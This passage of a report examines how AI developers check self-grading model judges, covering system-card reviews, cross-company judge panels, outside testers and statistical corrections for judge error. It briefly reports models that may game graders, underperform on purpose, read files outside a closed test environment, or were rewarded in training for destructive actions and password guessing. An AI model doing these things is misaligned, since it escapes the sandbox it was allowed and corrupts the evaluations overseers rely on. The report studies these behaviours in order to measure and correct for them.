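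Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements. But it objected that the draft concluded the model's speculation about how graders would score its work had not affected its behaviour, although no test had looked specifically for a model that games its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

The September review, by Mythos 5, was also favourable. Its reservations concerned what the draft left out, and Anthropic published them with its replies:

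| Mythos 5's reservation | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|
| Staff had grouped one reported incident with two similar observations, which the draft covered only in general terms | Describing them requires permission from third parties, and neither is as concerning as the reported incident |
| The draft left out a borderline audit result on sensitive content | The result was within the range of random variation |
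| The list of blind spots omitted some that staff had identified, such as few scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours | Some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of sessions to measure well |

Mythos 5 noted that it was a different model from the one under assessment, but it was partly reviewing an account of its own work, because it had been an investigator and the only judge in the audit. Mythos Preview was also partly reviewing an account of its own work in May, as it had been one of that audit's two investigators and judges.

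The reviews aren't independent of each other by default either. In May, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview would look up its review of the previous system card and write a very similar one unless the prompt told it not to. Two favourable reviews could therefore reflect only one assessment.

This kind of review works best for finding differences between the draft and what staff already know. A comparison of texts is easier to check than a judgement of whether a model is safe, and this one did find omissions. But if neither the staff nor the audit noticed a behaviour, the internal discussions won't mention it, and the reviewer has nothing to compare with the draft.

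### Judges from other companies

The most direct response to criticism of same-family judges is to add judges from other families. The May system card includes results from Petri, an open-source audit similar to Anthropic's own. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that maintains Petri, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the investigators, and Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every transcript.

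Opus 4.8 was the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures when the three judges' scores were averaged. This is stronger evidence than a score from Claude judges alone, because two of the three judges were other companies' models.

Anthropic reports the average of the three judges' scores but not the separate scores, which would have shown whether Opus 4.7 rated Claude more favourably than the other judges did. If each judge favours its own family, the panel could also give models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google an advantage in a ranking over models from other companies, which have no judge on the panel.

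Petri also used only 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as the internal audit. It had no real tools, so the investigator had to invent every file and tool result. Judges from different companies can still share errors, as Kohli's panel of nine did.

### Testers from outside the company

Outside organisations can choose different tests as well as different judges. The UK AI Security Institute had an early version of Opus 4.8 work as a research agent in a simulated AI company. The institute found no cases of the model spontaneously sabotaging safety research, which Anthropic considers consistent with its own findings. The institute advised caution because it had tested few scenarios and the model could reliably distinguish the tests from real use.

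The September system card reports that a partner organisation found Fable 5.1 had read files outside its closed test environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner rated the incident as borderline rather than severe. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents that its own evaluations missed.

The internal audit may never have created a similar situation, so this doesn't show that a Claude judge was too lenient. Outside testers miss things too. When the partner searched its older records, it found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test.

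Outside testers also depend on the developer for access and information. Under an unpaid agreement, the independent evaluator METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could carry out AI research. Relying partly on information that Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview, it concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these arrangements at the top of the summary.

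### What people read

People can also check the judges by reading transcripts themselves. The September assessment generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them. How well this check works depends on how the developer chooses which transcripts the experts read.

In April, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.6 screen 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs that the tested model was underperforming on purpose. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that Sonnet had scored above a set level, and found one genuine case. This review removed false alarms, but because it covered only flagged transcripts, it couldn't reveal any case that Sonnet had missed in the other 980 or so.

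Manual review can find problems that automated checks miss. While Mythos 5.1 was in training, manual review showed that some computer tasks rewarded it for destructive actions or for guessing passwords. Anthropic notes that model-based classifiers often can't determine what counts as cheating in such complex tasks. When Anthropic reviewed all these tasks, it found that about half either encouraged cheating or made it possible.

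Anthropic had tried to find such flaws before training, but it had tested some of the tasks with older models that weren't capable enough to discover the same shortcuts. An older model from the same family can therefore be a poor tester even if it isn't biased towards that family. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of these flaws when they get much more computing time and better prompts.

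People at the company also decide what the results mean. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but asks what test result would have met it. Without a stated cut-off, outsiders can't tell whether an error in the scores would have changed the decision.

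## How can a self-grading judge be checked and its scores corrected?

To find what a judge missed, developers need to review a random sample of everything it graded, because reviewing only flagged transcripts can't reveal those misses. They can also use the sample to correct the judge's scores.

### Labelling a random sample

The check takes five steps:

1. Settle on the judge's model, prompt and settings.
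2. For each generator, draw a random sample of the outputs that the judge has graded.
3. Label each output as good or bad, using people, a test program or an answer key. People shouldn't see the judge's verdict or the generator's name while they label, because either could influence them.
4. For each generator, calculate the true-pass rate, which is the share of good outputs that the judge passed.
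5. Do the same for the bad outputs, which gives the false-pass rate.

Separate rates matter because overall accuracy can hide a high false-pass rate. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET research group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models judged their own and each other's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. The models passed more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

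A judge has to be tested with the prompt the developer will actually use. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe an answer that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the answer against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains the rule. All the models they tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. A false-pass rate measured one criterion at a time may therefore understate the rate for a judge that sees the full checklist.

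The labels need checking too, because any correction will reproduce their mistakes. *Build an expert judge*, in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, recommends having several experts label the same cases and aiming for agreement (kappa) of at least 0.61 between them.

### Correcting the pass rate

A judge passes some good outputs and some bad ones, so its observed pass rate is a mixture:

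observed rate = true pass rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate

The "true pass rate" here is the share of outputs that are really good. Solving for it gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges:

true pass rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

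Suppose a judge passes 80% of its own outputs and 80% of another model's, but is more lenient with its own bad ones:

| | Its own outputs | The other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Good outputs passed | 95% | 95% |
| Bad outputs passed | 40% | 25% |
| Calculation | (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) | (0.80 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) |
| Corrected pass rate | 72.7% | 78.6% |

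The raw scores are equal, but the other model is really almost six points better. The correction works whatever the reason for the leniency. The judge may favour its own style, or its own mistakes may be harder to spot, and matched wrong answers help to show which.

A lenient judge's raw score can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that wrongly passed and wrongly failed outputs cancel out at one particular true pass rate, and that the raw score is too low above that rate. For this judge's own outputs, that rate is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 89%. If 95% of its outputs were good, it would pass only 92% of all its outputs, because the good ones it wrongly failed would outnumber the bad ones it wrongly passed.

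### How precise is the corrected rate?

The developer can only estimate the judge's two rates from the labelled sample. If that sample held 200 of the judge's own outputs, about 145 would be good and 55 bad. The 40% false-pass rate would then be estimated from 22 passes among the 55 bad outputs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 53%.

Let g be the true pass rate, t the true-pass rate and f the false-pass rate. If the judge has graded so many outputs that the observed rate is practically exact, then:

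variance of the corrected rate = [g² × t(1 − t) / number of good labels + (1 − g)² × f(1 − f) / number of bad labels] / (t − f)²

With 200 labels per model, the margin of error is about 8 points either way for the 72.7% and 5.5 for the other model's 78.6%. The difference between them is 5.8 points, with a margin of 9.7, so these labels can't establish which model is better. Reducing that margin to 5.8 points would take about 550 labels per model.

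*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The interval is that narrow partly because the corrected pass rate is zero, so the half that would fall below zero is cut off. In the paper's test on real votes from Chatbot Arena, the intervals for six models' win rates were on average 18 to 27 points wide, and they contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. In simulations, an interval calculated from the raw score alone almost never contained the true rate.

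Labelling extra outputs of the less common kind can help. The same paper suggests starting with 10 good and 10 bad outputs, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide how many more of each to label. A developer shouldn't find bad outputs by picking ones the judge failed, because that sample would contain too few of the bad outputs it passed, making the false-pass rate look lower than it is.

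### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unstable when a judge barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the correction's denominator, which is the difference between the judge's pass rates for good and bad outputs. If a judge passes 95% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones, the difference is 0.05, so an error of one point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by 20 points. The corrected rate can even fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The judges in the AICET test passed more than 75% of the incorrect feedback, so a one-point error in their observed rates would change the corrected rates by at least four points.

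A more likely mistake with a self-grading judge is to reuse rates measured on another generator's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this works only if the judge treats all generators alike, which a judge with self-preference does not. If the developer in the example measured the 25% false-pass rate on the other model's outputs and applied it to the judge's own, the corrected score would be 78.6% for both models. The judge's own score would still include the effect of self-preference, but it would now look as if someone had checked it.

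The judge's error rates can also vary within one generator's outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct the results for a set of 65,704 pairs, which assumes, as the study acknowledges, that the rates hold across the full set. To calculate confidence intervals, it repeatedly resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other, while also varying the judge's error rates.

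Even 94 labels can be too few when what is being counted is rare. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate between about 1% and 9%. If the judge labelled 5% of pairs as similar, the true figure could be more than 4%, or all of those labels could be mistakes. A safety audit that looks for rare misbehaviour has the same problem.

One response is to let the judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs, such as answers to easy and hard questions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that allows this. Each group then needs enough labels of its own.

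AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a majority vote of the same 14 judges reduced the largest error in any generator's score only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting every output that at least four judges rejected cut the largest error to 2.8%. A statistical correction fitted to human labels for five of the generators cut it to 1.2%, but the labelling took about 200 hours of work.

### Removing the judge's average error

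Prediction-powered estimation uses the labels differently. It doesn't need separate rates for good and bad outputs:

1. Have the judge grade all the outputs and calculate its pass rate.
2. Label a random sample of those outputs.
3. In the sample, subtract the judge's pass rate from the pass rate according to the labels. This gives the average correction.
4. Add this correction to the judge's overall pass rate.

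Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. In a labelled sample of 200, it passes 160, but only 145 should pass according to the labels. The average correction is therefore −15/200, or −7.5 percentage points, which gives a corrected pass rate of about 72.5%.

This works for any judge, however biased, as long as the sample is random, though a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. A developer can therefore take a weighted average of this estimate and the plain pass rate in the labelled sample, giving this estimate more weight the more closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels. With the best weight, the average is never less precise than the plain pass rate alone.

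The methods make different use of the same 200 labels. These are the margins of error for the judge's own outputs in the example, assuming the judge has graded a very large number of them:

| Method | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Pass-rate correction | ±8.0 |
| Labels alone, ignoring the judge | ±6.2 |
| Prediction-powered estimation | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered estimation with the best weight | ±4.9 |

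The pass-rate correction does worse than ignoring the judge because it doesn't use the fact that 145 of the 200 sampled outputs were good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the correction beats the labels alone. A judge equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time, and more often unless about half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the task matters as much as the judge.

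An important advantage of the pass-rate correction is that it can use old labels. Suppose the developer has a labelled sample from an earlier version of the generator, in which only half the outputs were good. The judge's average error on that sample is 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5 points, so prediction-powered estimation would give 62.5% for the current outputs instead of 72.7%. The pass-rate correction would still give 72.7%, provided the judge's two rates hadn't changed, which is doubtful if the new version makes subtler mistakes.

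### Why self-grading saves few labels

How many labels can a judge save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit. They compare the variance of an estimate that uses the judge with the variance of one that uses labels alone. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels, then each label can be worth at most:

1 / (1 − r²) labels

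They prove that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered estimation with the best weight if the sample is random and the method treats the judge as a black box. They also prove that r² is at most 0.5 whenever the judge agrees with the labels no more often than the generator produces good outputs. In that case, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many outputs it grades.

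To see why, imagine a generator whose outputs are good 90% of the time and a judge that is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 outputs, 10 are bad and the judge makes 10 mistakes. What the judge is worth depends on where those mistakes fall:

| The judge's 10 mistakes | What 100 labels are worth with the judge's help |
|---|---|
| Fails 10 good outputs, after catching all 10 bad ones | 180 labels |
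| Fails 5 good outputs and passes 5 bad ones | 125 labels |
| Passes all 10 bad outputs | 100 labels |

Even in the first case, half of the judge's rejections are false alarms. Each judge makes as many mistakes as there are bad outputs, so its verdicts can't show clearly how many outputs are bad, and people have to label outputs to find out. All three judges agree with the labels 90% of the time, so agreement is a poor measure of how useful a judge is.

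This limit applies naturally to self-grading, because the judge and the generator are the same model and so the judge can't be more capable. If judging an answer is as hard as producing it, the model's verdicts will be right about as often as its answers. The model may well fall in the third row of the table. If it checks an answer against the same belief that produced it, it will pass all its own mistakes, and its verdicts won't reduce the number of labels needed.

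The factor-two limit doesn't apply when checking is easier than solving, as with the satisfiability problems on which self-correction worked well. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could in theory make each label worth up to four labels. But the gain may be small in practice. The self-grading judge in the worked example misjudges 14.5% of its outputs, while 27.3% of all its outputs are bad, so the limit doesn't apply to it, yet each label is still worth only 1.6.

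In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a real judge less than doubled the effective number of labels, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain pass or fail helped a little. In earlier work that they review, judges typically increased the effective number of labels by less than 50%.

Skipping the labels is unsafe. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a model's pass rate by up to 15 points in either direction, so in the worst case it could reverse the order of two models almost 30 points apart. They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. If a judge marks yes/no questions by its own answers, and every model it marks is right wherever the judge is right, the judge marks any further correct answers wrong, so the best model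 gets the lowest score.

### Letting the judge abstain

Another approach is to use a judge only where it is reliable. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence is above a threshold, and passes the remaining cases to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the case gets no verdict.

The developer chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The method then sets the threshold as follows:

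1. Collect about 500 comparisons that people have labelled.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the labels.
3. From that count, calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for bad luck in the sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last one before this upper limit exceeds 15%.

With a 90% target, the allowance for luck reduces the number of disagreements permitted among 300 accepted verdicts from 30 to about 22 (7%). When Jung and colleagues left out this allowance and chose the lowest threshold that met an 85% target in the labelled set, GPT-4 met the target on new data in only 54% of 1,000 trials. The full method met it in 91%, as designed.

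The threshold is only useful if the judge's confidence reflects how often it is right. When GPT-4 accepted every verdict to which it gave a probability of at least 85%, it kept 95% of the comparisons but met the target in only 0.1% of the trials. Jung and colleagues got better confidence estimates by asking the same question with five prompts, each containing different examples of human choices, and averaging the results. Their chain of judges, from Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, gave verdicts on 63% of the comparisons, and only 17.5% of those verdicts came from GPT-4. Using five prompts made the chain almost three times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once, but a version with one prompt cost a third less than GPT-4 and still gave verdicts on 61% of the comparisons.

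The guarantee assumes that the labelled comparisons come from the same source as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption, using answers from models that weren't in the labelled set. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but they didn't test it on a judge's own outputs.

A judge can be confident but wrong when it grades its own output. The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a group, so it can hold even when many verdicts on one model's outputs are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 900 verdicts on other models' outputs, of which 95% are right, and 100 on its own, of which 50% are right. Overall, 90.5% are right, which meets a 90% target. Averaging over several prompts won't remove an error that the judge repeats with every prompt. A developer therefore has to set the threshold for self-graded outputs using labels for those outputs.

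Dorner and colleagues warn that abstaining can also distort a pass rate. If 70 of 100 outputs are good and the judge gives verdicts on 60 good ones and 10 bad ones, the pass rate comes out at 86% even if every verdict is right. To avoid this, people have to label the skipped outputs, or at least a random sample of them.

### Improving the judge before correcting it

Improving the judge reduces the error that needs correcting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt, using five models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows agreement with the labels on two benchmarks for a plain prompt, a prompt that requires step-by-step reasoning, and a combined method. The combined method uses reasoning and a list of criteria, runs each comparison in both orders, and records a tie if the two verdicts differ.

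| Judge | MT-Bench: plain / reasoning / combination | LLMBar: plain / reasoning / combination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 65.2% / 69.5% | 74.0% / 87.0% / 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 65.5% / 71.0% | 80.0% / 83.0% / 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.0% / 69.5% | 66.5% / 70.5% / 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 65.4% / 65.7% | 73.4% / 76.4% / 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 66.2% / 65.5% | 83.5% / 83.5% / 76.5% |

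The combination clearly raised agreement for three judges on MT-Bench (Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama) but sharply lowered it for three on LLMBar. The rule about ties probably explains much of this difference. People who compared answers for MT-Bench could call a tie, so a tie was sometimes the right verdict. In LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake. Reasoning was the safer choice, since it never lowered agreement on either benchmark. Soumik highlights that the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on MT-Bench, but with 400 comparisons its 1.5-point lead over Claude and Llama is well within the margin of error.

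The largest bias in the study was a preference for formatted text. Soumik showed the judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Reasoning reduced this bias in Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't remove it. Giving all answers the same formatting before judging would address it more directly.

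Soumik also found almost no position bias, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. The result therefore doesn't rule out position bias when the answers differ. The self-preference results are also hard to interpret because, as Soumik notes, answers that two models wrote independently may differ in quality.

Any change to the judge changes its error rates. The human labels remain valid, so the developer can run the new judge on the same sample and recalculate the error rates. But if the developer uses those labels to choose among nine versions, the winner will look slightly better than it is, so it's worth setting some labels aside for the final measurement.

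### What current guidance recommends

In October 2026 Google published a three-part method for auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises:

- Measure stability by having the judge score the same output several times. Large variation suggests that the criteria are too vague.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa instead of raw agreement.
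- Use several judges. Separate judges can each score one criterion, to limit the halo effect, and at least two different models should assess the same output so that developers can see where they diverge.

Comparing its scores with human scores is the most important check on a self-grading judge, because a biased judge can be perfectly stable and different models often share errors. The advice to correct agreement for chance is sound, because across the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance.

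Developers can supplement such an audit with deliberately difficult cases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that generates tests for a given judge and set of criteria, using ambiguous or subtle material. These tests can reveal weaknesses that a small random sample would miss, but their error rates can't be used to correct scores because the tests don't represent ordinary outputs.

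A developer who calculates a single kappa for all generators together can still miss self-preference. In the worked example, with equal numbers of outputs from the two models, the judge's overall kappa would be 0.66, above the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers recommends for human labellers. Calculated separately, kappa would be 0.72 for the other model's outputs and 0.60 for the judge's own.
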